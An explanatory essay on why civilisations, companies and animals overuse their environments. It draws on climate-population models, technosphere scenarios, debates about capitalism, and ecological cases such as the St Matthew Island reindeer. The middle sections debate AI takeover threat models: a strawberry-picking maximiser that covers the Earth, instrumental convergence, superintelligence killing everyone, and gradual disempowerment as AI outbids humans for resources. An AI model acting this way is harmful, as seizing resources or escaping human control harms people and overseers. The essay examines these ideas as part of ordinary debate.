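Greenhouse gases can do serious damage long before waste heat does, so Frank and several colleagues also modelled how a growing population might affect its climate. In a simple model from 2018, a population consumes a resource and this gradually makes the planet less suitable for it. They found three kinds of trajectory:

- The population levels off smoothly and lasts.
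- It grows quickly, overshoots, and loses some of its members.
- It collapses rapidly towards zero.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, added a more realistic climate. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans dominate many of Earth's natural systems.) They follow a population *N*, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air *P*, and the average temperature *T*. The population changes according to

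d*N*/d*t* = min[*NR*₀(1 + (*P* − *P*₀)/Δ*P*), *R*₀(*N*max − *N*)] − *NR*₀((*T* − *T*₀)/Δ*T*)².

The expression in square brackets represents growth. *R*₀ is the growth rate before industry, and the rate rises with carbon dioxide because Savitch and colleagues use carbon dioxide as a measure of technology. An increase of Δ*P*, set at 30 parts per million, doubles the original rate. The second part of the bracket keeps the population below *N*max, the most people the planet can support, and "min" means that the smaller of the two parts applies. The last term represents deaths from warming. It rises with the square of the temperature change and depends on Δ*T*, the civilisation's tolerance for warming, which is 5 degrees in the main version.

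Carbon dioxide increases in proportion to the population:

d*P*/d*t* = *CN*,

where *C* is the amount each person adds per year. A climate model then calculates the temperature from the carbon dioxide and the planet's distance from its star.

For example, suppose the planet can support 20 billion people and already has 10 billion. Crowding limits growth to *R*₀ × 10 billion a year. Once the temperature has risen by 5 degrees, warming kills the same number each year, so the population stops growing at half the planet's limit. With further warming, it shrinks.

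Savitch and colleagues started their model of Earth in 1820, with 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The model reproduces the rise in population and temperature over the next two centuries very well, but they had adjusted the death rate to fit the population data and the emissions per person to fit the temperature data. The match shows that the equations can describe Earth's recent past, but it does not independently test the model's later results, in which the population begins to fall.

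They then moved the planet to different orbits and varied its starting level of carbon dioxide. The outcome depends mainly on a climate-forcing parameter, γ, which compares how long the population takes to grow with how long a fully populated planet would take to warm by Δ*T*. Earth's value is 1.94. If γ is well above 1, the warming comes first and cuts growth short, whereas if it is well below 1, the population nearly fills the planet before the warming matters much.

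| Carbon dioxide at the start (parts per million) | γ | Largest population, as a share of the planet's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 181 | 0.1% |
| 284 | 2.7 | 53% |
| 5,500 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 24,000 | 0.09 | 98.5% |

The warming from added carbon dioxide depends on the proportional increase. Adding 284 parts per million to Earth's pre-industrial air would double its carbon dioxide, but adding the same amount to air that already contained 5,500 parts per million would increase it by only about 5 percent. Planets far from their star need a lot of carbon dioxide to stay warm enough for liquid water, so burning fuel there changes the temperature less.

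Savitch and colleagues conclude that warming cuts growth short on "most" of the planets they consider suitable for complex life, but they give no overall percentage. Only the planets with the most distant orbits at each starting temperature have γ below 1. Civilisations that tolerate more warming decline more slowly, but even with a tolerance of 10 degrees, 22.2 percent of the simulated civilisations lost a fifth of their peak population in less than 200 years.

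"Most" refers to an evenly spaced set of orbits and temperatures, which may not resemble the planets where civilisations arise. Savitch and colleagues also left out planets that began with more than 5,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because high levels harm most animals on Earth. Burning fuel would warm these excluded planets the least. If intelligent animals can evolve in such air, the share of civilisations at risk is lower than the model suggests, although some might still run short of food or other necessities as they filled their planets.

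### Which premises are physics

The model's conclusion also depends on how the civilisation gets its energy, how it uses its wealth and how it reacts to trouble.

Burning carbon produces carbon dioxide, which warms a planet whether its inhabitants are humans or aliens. But nothing in physics requires a civilisation to keep burning carbon. A planet might have little coal or oil, or its inhabitants might switch to sunlight or nuclear power. Savitch and colleagues use carbon dioxide to measure technology, so a civilisation in their model can't become more advanced without polluting more. They mention wind and solar power as subjects for future models.

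The link between technology and births is a social assumption. It was reasonable for much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when better farming and medicine allowed populations to grow faster. Since the 1960s, however, the growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half, while total energy use has continued to rise. Many people have chosen to have smaller families as they became richer. The model leaves out this choice, because only crowding and warming can slow its population growth.

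The civilisation also never responds to the warming. Emissions per person stay the same, and the model includes no natural removal of carbon dioxide, which would take around a million years. The planet keeps getting hotter as long as anyone is alive, so every civilisation in the model must eventually decline, including those that first fill their planets. The simulations can show how easily a civilisation gets into trouble, but Savitch and colleagues explicitly leave its response for later work.

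This omission matters a great deal for the intelligence view. An intelligent species that wanted to survive would probably notice that its planet was overheating and try to do something about it. It might still fail, because the decline can begin within a couple of centuries of rapid growth, and millions of people who all understand the problem may be unable to agree on who should use less. In that case, their failure to agree would be a cause of the damage, along with their use of energy.

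### Ten futures for Earth

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu tried to avoid assuming a fixed growth rate. They described ten versions of Earth's technosphere (all of a civilisation's technology and its physical effects) a thousand years from now. They used general morphological analysis, a method in which planners list the possible values of several factors, combine them in every way, and discard the self-contradictory combinations.

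They began with three social factors. The economy could have scarcity or abundance, power could belong to one ruler, a few, everyone or nobody, and society could be hierarchical or distributed. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They scored each pair of values for consistency and rejected, for example, a single ruler in a society without a hierarchy. Only three combinations survived:

- scarcity and hierarchy under one ruler;
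- scarcity and hierarchy under a few rulers, the closest to the present;
- abundance in a distributed society where everyone shares power.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues did the same with five technological factors, including how much the technosphere overlaps with the living world and whether anyone designs it as a whole. These gave 360 combinations, of which they kept 11. They then matched the social and technological sets and merged similar ones, which reduced 5,760 possibilities to ten futures. They used the language model Claude to draft arguments and descriptions, but made the final judgements themselves. For each future, they then worked out how people would meet their basic needs, where they would live and how much land and energy they would use.

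| Future | State after 1,000 years | Energy use (today = 1) | Carbon dioxide in Earth's air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | No growth | 1.3 | 750 |
| Transhumanism | No growth | 5 | 280 |
| Out of Eden | No growth | 3 | 280 |
| Living with the Land | Stable after a collapse | 0.05 | 290 |
| Restoration | Stable after a collapse | 0.5 | 350 |
| Ouroboros | Alternating growth and collapse | 3 | 1,400 |
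| Big Brother is Watching | Growing 0.12% a year | 3 | 11,000 |
| Wild West | Growing 0.26% a year | 13 | 3,200 |
| Sword of Damocles | Growing 0.35% a year | 33 | 30,000 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Growing 0.98% a year | 17,000 | 280 |

For comparison, the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industry and contains about 420 in the present-day reference case. Deus Ex Machina is the only future in which energy use grows nearly as fast as Kardashev assumed. In it, sentient artificial intelligences leave Earth and build enormous structures across the solar system, while humans stay behind on a planet with pristine air. If all the energy these machines use became heat on Earth, it would amount to more than twice the sunlight Earth absorbs. Waste heat in Sword of Damocles, which uses the most energy of the other nine futures, would warm Earth by less than half a degree.

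Energy use is a poor guide to pollution in these futures. Big Brother is Watching, Ouroboros and Out of Eden all use about three times as much energy as people do today, but their carbon dioxide levels range from 11,000 parts per million down to 280. The people of Out of Eden have moved most of their technology into space and clean the air with scrubbers. Clean air doesn't always mean safe ecosystems. In Transhumanism, people have redesigned the whole living world to suit their tastes and altered 90 percent of Earth's surface, yet carbon dioxide is back to its pre-industrial level.

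Carbon dioxide stays at or below 750 parts per million in all five futures with abundance and shared power, while four of the five with scarcity have at least 1,400. Supporters of the incentives view might cite this pattern, but it mostly reflects which combinations Haqq-Misra and colleagues found believable. They chose the social conditions, decided which technologies would fit them, and estimated the pollution from population and land use, with adjustments for things like scrubbers. They say that other researchers using the same method might describe different worlds, and that their ten futures are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. Growth stops or alternates with collapse in six of the ten, but this doesn't mean that six in ten civilisations would follow those paths.

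Their method also partly explains why so few of the futures grow fast. They assume that everyone uses 75 gigajoules of energy a year, roughly the present average, because that is enough for a good life today. A population that stays the same size therefore can't increase its energy use, however rich it becomes. Perhaps people would be content with that amount, but whether they would is part of the dispute about whether growth will continue forever.

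### What the later papers add

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis used the ten futures to distinguish using more energy from occupying more space, which Kardashev's followers often treat as the same thing. They argue that the Kardashev scale is best understood as an upper limit on the starlight available within a given region. All ten futures fall below that limit. In the Golden Age future, the technosphere extends from Venus to Neptune, but people use only about a third more energy than we do now. So one civilisation might take little from a vast territory, while another might exhaust its planet without leaving it.

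Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in another paper of the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series, estimated the temperature in each future, mainly to work out what a telescope could detect from another star. In Big Brother is Watching, Wild West and Sword of Damocles, the inhabitants have to spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to prevent runaway warming, and Earth is still about 12 degrees warmer than before industry. In Golden Age, where everyone has plenty and growth has stopped, it is about 5 degrees warmer, which is as much warming as Savitch and colleagues assumed a civilisation could tolerate. Ending growth does not undo the effects of past growth, though the estimate depends on the pollution assumed in the scenario.

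*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates how often each civilisation would collapse over the thousand years. A civilisation begins with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. After a period of inactivity, it recovers part of the original stock and starts again.

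Ouroboros, for example, starts with 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It is inactive for 70 years, recovers 35 percent of its original stock, and uses this up in another 215 years. After another 70 inactive years, it is active for the remaining 30 or so. In total, it is active for about 860 of the 1,000 years, close to the average of 87 percent that Blanco and colleagues found in 200 runs with slightly varied numbers.

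Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, and Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The other seven collapsed every time. In six of those seven, the results depended most on how fast the civilisation used its resources and how much it recovered after a collapse. In the seventh, Sword of Damocles, random disasters mattered more.

Blanco and colleagues chose most of these numbers to fit the stories, and acknowledge that they did not base them on observations. Golden Age and Out of Eden survive because they use up nothing and have no disasters. Living with the Land, whose people use simple tools and a twentieth of today's energy, has the fastest resource depletion of all ten futures and is active only 38 percent of the time. Its depletion rate could reasonably be set much lower, which would make it last longer. The stock also never grows back while a civilisation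 is active, so any civilisation that uses it must eventually run out. This describes a society living on coal fairly well, but not one living on sunlight, forests or fish, because those resources can last indefinitely if people don't take them faster than they are replaced.

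## Whether the fear describes capitalism

A civilisation that uses more energy every year resembles a company that promises its investors growth every year. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks a similar resemblance explains why so many people in the technology industry expect a superintelligent machine to strip the planet. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. As the AI redesigns itself to pick more, it might destroy civilisation and turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields.

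Musk meant this as a warning about machines. Chiang turns it into an argument about the people who find it convincing:

1. The imagined machine grows without limit and ignores everything except its goal.
2. Technology companies behave in the same way. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and become monopolies.
3. Nobody has defined superintelligence well enough to say what form it would take. It could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow.
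4. So when people in Silicon Valley picture a ruthless maximiser, they are drawing on their own surroundings and not on any knowledge of superintelligence.

Chiang also finds it odd that a machine cleverer than any human would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, which most adults can do. He calls this ability insight and says that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism rewards them for letting the market decide what is good. Chiang wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he doesn't want to abolish it.

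The argument from insight is weak, because whether a plan is good depends on what one wants. People can understand that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, yet still use contraception. Similarly, a machine might understand that nobody wanted a planet covered in strawberries and still keep planting them.

### Companies as slow machines

The novelist Charles Stross developed the comparison further in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He described corporations as slow artificial intelligences that appeared some time between 1553 and 1844. A corporation has goals, can outlive its founders, and can replace any of its employees, including the chief executive. Whatever it sells, it also has to bring in revenue, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will take it over.

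This is a selection argument, like Hanson's about colonists. The managers of a car company may be no greedier than anyone else, but companies that neglect revenue disappear. Stross counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year among the side effects of selling cars. He also credits government regulation with making cars much safer than they were in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional.

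Stross sees regulation as the main protection against such companies, but he describes two ways it fails. Regulators often come from the industry they supervise, because few other people understand it, and they may favour their former colleagues. Rules can also come too late. Uber had operated for about eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

Stross notes that a company, unlike Musk's machine, has several goals. It pursues its official business, seeks profits and new markets, and has to satisfy whoever is in charge. Companies are therefore an imperfect model of a machine whose only goal is strawberries.

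### Alexander's reply

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the resemblance but rejects Chiang's conclusion. He points out that a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star is no reason to think engineers will never build one. He also thinks it is too easy to accuse people of projecting their own faults onto something else. His joke example is that Einstein, a star of physics who drew resources away from other university departments, naturally imagined stars that suck in everything around them.

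Alexander adds that the idea didn't come from Silicon Valley. He credits it to Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Chiang could answer that Oxford and Chicago are in capitalist countries too. But his explanation would then apply to nearly everyone who has an opinion on the matter, including people who find the strawberry story absurd, so it couldn't explain why some people believe the story and others don't.

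Another explanation for the resemblance, from Alexander, is that companies and imagined machines both optimise for a narrow target, as evolution does for reproduction and politics does for winning elections. Facebook's employees know that people value friendships away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If Alexander is right, companies are evidence in favour of the fear, because they show that a system can neglect things that everyone in it cares about.

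The factual dispute is mostly about Chiang's third step, which Alexander leaves largely to his readers. One of them made the instrumental convergence argument, replying that if he cared only about proving theorems and had enough power, he would turn other people's atoms into an extension of his brain. Another pointed out that a machine mathematician that stayed in its laboratory wouldn't prevent a different machine from taking over the world.

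That second reply means that uncertainty about the form of superintelligence isn't very reassuring. Suppose only one design in ten is dangerous and people build 50 machines of independent designs. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 45 or so harmless machines would not prevent a dangerous one from doing damage, but they might be strong enough to stop it.

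### What an accusation of projection can do

The charge of projection is fairly strong against Hawking's argument, because he told us to look at ourselves and cited Columbus. Columbus sailed for a monarchy that wanted gold, territory and converts, and he expected a share of the profits. If those incentives explain his conduct, a species with different institutions might treat weaker life differently, and human history would be a poor guide to its behavior.

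The same charge can't refute Omohundro's argument about the chess robot or the theorem of Turner and colleagues, because neither uses human history as a premise. It can help us find where a mistake might be. For example, people who live among growing companies may be too quick to assume that an agent always prefers a slightly higher score. But a critic would then have to show that the assumption is false of the agents in question, as Thorstad and Gallow try to do. Chiang himself later took this approach to the related idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the idea's assumptions and found it less plausible the more closely he looked.

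Some technologists do think about growth in the way Chiang describes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses "effective accelerationism", a movement whose supporters hold that human wants are infinite and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards forever. But they welcome limitless growth, while Musk fears it. Life in Silicon Valley might explain why such growth seems natural to both, but it doesn't explain why they react to it differently.

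### Communists in space

People can project their hopes as well as their fears. Minazzoli, a member of Posadas's communist organisation, argued that any civilisation advanced enough to visit Earth would certainly not be malicious, and that its technology could free humans from scarcity, according to Protean's *The Bad Light* (2019). Posadas took up the idea in *Flying saucers, the process of matter and energy* (1968). Because people who reported meeting aliens never mentioned being attacked, he inferred that the visitors had no need of war and must have "a societal organisation superior to our own". He wanted to ask them for help in abolishing poverty and capitalism, though he does not explicitly call them socialists.

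Reports of flying saucers are poor evidence about alien politics, and Posadas conceded that most of them were fantasy. His other argument, which doesn't depend on them, is that scientists need money, so they study what their funders want, and this limits what they can discover. In capitalist countries, he argued, the funders want profit and power. According to Jacobin's *Aliens Are Probably Communists* (2025), this is why Posadas found a capitalist society spanning several planets inconceivable.

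Posadas also blamed Soviet bureaucrats for holding back science. Yet the Soviet Union and the United States had both sent people into space seven years before he wrote, and a year after he wrote, American astronauts landed on the Moon in spacecraft built by private companies. Both countries achieved more than his argument would have led us to expect, though he could still be right about interstellar travel, since neither has come close to reaching another star.

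Charles Mudede, writing in The Stranger, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that sustained technological progress happens only under capitalism, with its constant pressure to increase profits. For most of history, people made discoveries and then lost them. In Tasmania, for instance, people gave up complex tools their ancestors had used. Mudede sees no reason to expect capitalism on other planets, so he thinks we are unlikely to meet aliens with starships.

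If Mudede is right about technology, any starfaring aliens we met would probably have gone through something like capitalism, and would be more likely to have the habits Chiang worries about. The Soviet space programme also counts against Mudede's view, although its engineers built on science from capitalist countries and were racing against one. We have only one planet to generalise from, so we can't tell whether capitalism is necessary for starships, prevents them or has little to do with them.

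### Humanity or capitalism

Earth's recent history is a better test of whether capitalism causes ecological destruction. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), object to the name "Anthropocene" because it implies that the whole human species is responsible for what some of its members did. They argue that the control of fire, to which some accounts trace climate change, can't explain why emissions took off when and where they did, because people had used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine. Intelligence can't explain this either, since the British of 1800 were no cleverer than their ancestors or their contemporaries in India.

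Rich capitalist countries had less than a fifth of the world's population in 2008, but had produced nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Malm argues that British cotton manufacturers switched from water power to steam, even though water was cheaper, because steam let them build mills in towns, where they could easily find workers and replace the ones who made trouble. If this is right, the first large fossil-fuel industry grew out of a conflict between employers and workers, and equally intelligent people could have settled it differently.

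The historian Jason W. Moore prefers the name "Capitalocene" and dates the change much earlier, to the colonial trade that began in the fifteenth century. On the island of Madeira, planters cut down forests for fuel to boil sugar, and production collapsed within a few decades of its peak. Moore argues that capitalism depends on cheap nature and labour, so it has to keep finding new places to take them from. The planters behaved rather like the colonists in Hanson's model, who use up an oasis and move on.

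The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, one of the best-known critics of this view, asks us to imagine a fairer world with the same number of people and the same fossil fuels, and concludes that its climate crisis would be worse. We can check this with another pair of figures from Malm and Hornborg, who report that the richest 7 percent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions early this century, while the poorest 45 percent produced 7 percent. Total emissions would have been about seven times as large if everyone had emitted as much as the average person in the richest group, and about a sixth as large if everyone had emitted as little as the average person in the poorest group.

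Inequality shows that the species as a whole didn't cause the warming, but it doesn't show that capitalism did. Wealth from fossil fuels would warm the planet whoever owned it, and Soviet planners did great ecological damage without private ownership. Malm and Moore have a stronger case about why particular people chose coal or cleared a forest. Their evidence supports the incentives view better than it supports the claim that only capitalism's incentives matter.

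### Whether capitalism has to grow

O'Neill and colleagues blame something more specific, the pursuit of endless growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. They work in post-growth economics, whose proponents want rich countries to aim for wellbeing and sustainability instead. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. More efficient technology may not help much, because it makes production cheaper and people then make and buy more, which economists call the rebound effect.

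Economists argue about whether capitalism has a growth imperative, meaning that it must grow to keep working. A society can decide to stop pursuing growth, but that would be much harder if its economy collapsed without growth.

Interest on debt is one suggested cause, because borrowers owe more money than banks lent them. Suppose the only money in existence is 100 coins, which a bank has lent to a baker at 5 percent interest. The baker can repay all 105 coins without the bank lending more, by paying the five coins of interest first and using them again to repay the loan after the bank's owners spend them on bread. The economist Mathias Binswanger argued in 2009 that banks have to keep part of the interest as capital, so not all of it comes back and some growth is necessary. In 2015, Tim Jackson and Peter Victor simulated an economy with interest-bearing debt that could remain stable without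 growth, and concluded that interest alone doesn't make growth necessary.

Rising productivity is another possible cause. If workers produce 2 percent more per hour each year and total output stays the same, the economy needs only half as many hours of work after 35 years. Everyone could then work 20 hours a week instead of 40, or half the workers could lose their jobs. Governments usually avoid the choice by encouraging growth. This pressure to grow is real, but laws about working hours can change it.

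Competition also forces many firms to expand, but one bakery can double its sales while another closes, with no growth in total sales. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s and is still capitalist. This is evidence that capitalism can survive decades of very slow growth, though it doesn't show that capitalism could survive without any.

GDP can also grow while some kinds of damage decline. Since 1990, Britain's economy has grown by roughly 80 percent while greenhouse gas emissions within the country have fallen by about half, partly because it now imports goods it once made. O'Neill and colleagues are right that growth makes it harder to reduce the use of resources, but ending growth wouldn't be enough to prevent ecological damage, since a fishing fleet that catches the same amount every year can still deplete the stock.

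O'Neill and colleagues also argue that developing human-level AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth. This doesn't follow, because a system that learns to write software for a company doesn't necessarily learn to pursue the company's profits. The company would still decide what to build and how soon to release it, so its incentives could make an AI more dangerous even if the AI didn't pursue profit itself.

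### The farming colony

In *The Ultrasocial Origin of the Anthropocene* (2013) and later papers, the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall blame the shift to agriculture, about 10,000 years ago, rather than human nature or capitalism. Farming produced surplus food, which could support larger groups in which people specialised. Larger groups could grow more food and take land from smaller ones. As people came to depend on one another's work, leaving became harder, and the group began to behave like an expanding colony whose growth didn't necessarily benefit its members.

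Gowdy and Krall call this way of living "ultrasocial" and compare it to how ants and termites live. Leafcutter ants grow fungus on pieces of leaf, divide the work among specialised castes, and live in colonies of up to several million. No ant understands the colony or plans its expansion. If the comparison holds, a group can take over its surroundings without intelligence or markets, as long as it produces its own food and competes with other groups.

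Most ants in a colony are sisters that don't reproduce, so they have little to gain by resisting it. Humans, by contrast, have children of their own, quarrel about how to divide the surplus, and sometimes overthrow their rulers. They can also notice that their society's expansion is harmful and make a rule against it.

Population figures suggest that farming only partly explains human population growth. The world had perhaps 5 million people when agriculture began. Over the next 8,000 years the population grew to about 200 million, an average of around 0.05 percent a year. From 1804 to 2022 it rose from one billion to eight billion, or about 0.95 percent a year. Farming may have started the expansion, but something else made it some 20 times faster. Industry, medicine and capitalism are all candidates.

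The farming argument may, however, give more reason than Chiang's to worry about extraterrestrials. A species probably can't build starships unless a surplus frees some of its members from finding food. If surpluses usually turn groups into expanding colonies, most spacefaring species will have been through that stage, whatever economic system they adopted later. But they might also have had a very long time to grow out of it.

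### Who owns the dangerous machine

The argument about capitalism returned when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A reviewer for the British socialist group Workers Power accepts their warning that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but rejects their remedy, an international treaty to supervise powerful computers. The reviewer argues that nobody will make AI safe while capitalists control it and compete for profit, and that workers should take over the laboratories and data centres and use AI for democratic planning. A writer for the Australian communist party CPA (M-L) likewise sees socialist revolution as the only solution.

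These reviewers think the danger is real, so they don't use Chiang's argument. They blame capitalism for making companies rush toward that danger. Public ownership might well reduce the rush. But the Workers Power reviewer also explains that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand how they work inside, and a change of owner wouldn't solve that. The reviewer names rivalry between states as another cause of the race, and that rivalry might continue between socialist states.

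The opposite view is that the profit motive will protect us. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* starts from the thought that technology companies relentlessly maximise profit, and that killing all of humanity is not profitable. The book left the reviewer unsure.

The reviewer had reason to be unsure, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Imagine a company worth $500 billion that can launch a system with a 99 percent chance of earning $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected gain is $49.5 billion and the expected loss to shareholders, if they count only their shares, is $5 billion, so the launch looks like an excellent investment. Everyone else on Earth bears most of the risk and has no say in the decision. Shareholders also want to stay alive, but they may think a rival will take the same risk if their company doesn't.

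### Losing control without a power-seeking machine

In all these arguments, the danger is a single machine that seizes what it wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control even if no machine ever tried to take power. They say economies and governments serve people as well as they do now because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. The money you spend on coffee probably comes from somebody who needs your work.

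Governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and share some power with them. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so one that killed too many of them would die out. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could remove all these protections by doing the work more cheaply. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to spend on influencing politicians and public opinion.

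This could happen while people were getting richer. Suppose humans run 90 percent of an economy and their part grows 2 percent a year, while AI systems run the other 10 percent and their part grows 10 percent a year. After 60 years, the human part is 3.3 times its original size, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 9 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Prosperity may not last, because land is limited. The economy in this example has grown 33-fold. If the price of land has risen by as much, people whose incomes have grown 3.3-fold can afford only a tenth of the land they could before. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for the point at which people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Humans would then be the weaker life in their own economy, much like the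 horses that people stopped breeding once they had cars.

This scenario connects Stross's slow machines with faster ones. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* discusses attempts to automate corporations, such as a leaderless investment fund whose members vote on how to allocate its money. A company that made all its decisions by computer would lose the employees who might object to what it was doing.

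Capitalism could speed up this process, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to states. A socialist government whose machines grew the food and fought the wars would need its citizens as little as a company needs the workers it has replaced. Both systems may already have incentives to neglect people, kept in check by their need for them. More capable machines would remove that need, so the harm would come from intelligence and incentives together.

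Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the kinds of feedback that make matters worse. People have organised against technologies and the companies that profited from them, and he expects major social conflict over AI. The conflict might start before the most powerful systems exist, because people act on what they expect, just as a bank can fail only because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money.

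Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they have an answer to part of Jedlička's objection. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a tax revolt works because the government needs the tax. Both become weaker as machines take over more of the work, so people would have to resist while employers and governments still depended on them.

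## Overuse without markets: microbes, deer, hunters and Soviet whalers

Animals lack human intelligence, and prehistoric hunters and planned economies lacked capitalism, so we can use these cases to test the two explanations for overuse separately.

### Microbes that changed the air

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, and give off oxygen as waste. At first, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes reacted with this oxygen and kept it out of the air. Eventually the microbes produced oxygen faster than these reactions could remove it, and it began to build up in the air, which geologists call the Great Oxidation.

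Geologists can date the rise of oxygen in the air because some mixtures of sulphur isotopes (atoms of sulphur with different masses) form only in air with almost no oxygen. In 2000, the geochemist James Farquhar and colleagues reported that these mixtures disappear from the rocks sometime between 2,450 and 2,090 million years ago. Later studies put the change near the start of that period.

Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. Those near the surface probably died, leaving survivors only in places the oxygen didn't reach, such as deep mud. The oxygen may also have destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, which could help explain the severe ice ages of that time. Nobody knows how many species died out, because microbes leave few fossils that we can tell apart.

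Animals later came to depend on this oxygen, but it was a disaster for much of the life that existed then. A cyanobacterium that produced less oxygen would have grown more slowly, and its neighbours would have taken its place. Hanson expects the same kind of selection among the stars, and here it acted on organisms without brains.

### Reindeer on an island

In 1944, the United States Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. The island had thick mats of lichen and no wolves. By the summer of 1957, the herd had grown to about 1,350. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) calculated an average growth rate of 34 percent a year. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the males weighed 46 to 61 percent more than males in domestic herds.

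When the biologist David Klein returned in 1963, he counted 6,000 reindeer, or about 18 per square kilometre. The herd had still been growing by 28 percent a year, but the Geophysical Institute's *When reindeer paradise turned purgatory* reports that the reindeer had become smaller and had fewer surviving young. By the summer of 1966 there were 42 left. Only one was male, and he was probably unable to breed, according to the institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*. The survivors died over the next decade or so.

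Klein blamed a shortage of food made worse by the weather. Miller, Barry and Calvert question this in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, arguing that bad weather can cause such a collapse even when an island has enough food overall. If they are right, overgrazing may not have killed the herd. But the reindeer did damage the lichen. It remained much thicker on neighbouring Hall Island, where reindeer had never grazed, and the lichens that later grew back on St Matthew were mainly kinds that reindeer like less.

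Reindeer don't usually do this much damage. On the mainland, wolves kill some of them and the herds can move on when food runs short. Reindeer behaved the same way on St Matthew, but nothing there limited their numbers until they had already done the damage.

### Chimpanzees and their prey

Chimpanzees can plan and cooperate, so they are a closer comparison to humans. *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity* covers the Ngogo community in Uganda's Kibale National Park, which had about 200 members at the time of the study. They ate mostly fruit but also hunted other mammals, particularly red colobus monkeys.

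*Redtail and red colobus monkeys show intersite urinary cortisol concentration variation* reports that the chimpanzees killed as many as 188 red colobus in seven months. That was less than one monkey per chimpanzee, but as many as live in four or five colobus groups. The local population declined steeply within a decade. Observers counted 0.06 groups per kilometre walked at Ngogo, compared with 0.29 at Mainaro, another site in the park. The two forests may differ in other ways, so hunting may not explain the whole difference.

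A predator that eats only one species tends to decline along with its prey, which gives the prey a chance to recover. The Ngogo chimpanzees had plenty of fruit, and the primatologists David Watts and John Mitani found that the chimpanzees turned to other monkeys as red colobus became scarce. An animal with so much other food can hunt one species heavily without going hungry.

### The disappearance of large mammals

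Humans can eat even more kinds of food, and for most of their history they lived by hunting and gathering. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) concludes that humans were the main cause and that climate had little influence.

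To measure how much better small animals survived the extinctions, researchers used a database of all known mammal species from the last 129,000 years. They left out sea mammals, humans and species found only on islands, then calculated the share of species of each size that had died out. Very few species weighing between one and nine kilograms had died out. In a separate count of plant-eating land mammals weighing at least a tonne, 46 of 57 species, or 81 percent, had died out by AD 1000.

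Svenning and colleagues consider the bias towards large animals in these extinctions very robust, and they find no similar bias in any other extinction of the past 66 million years. Large bones survive better than small ones, which makes the loss of a large species easier to notice, but large animals are also rarer and leave fewer skeletons. Hunting would explain the bias well, because large animals breed slowly and hunters get a lot of meat from each one.

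The losses also varied by continent, from moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia to worse in northern Asia and Europe, worse still in the Americas, and nearly total in Australia and New Guinea. They tended to be greater where animals were less familiar with humans. African animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, while those in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters for the first time.

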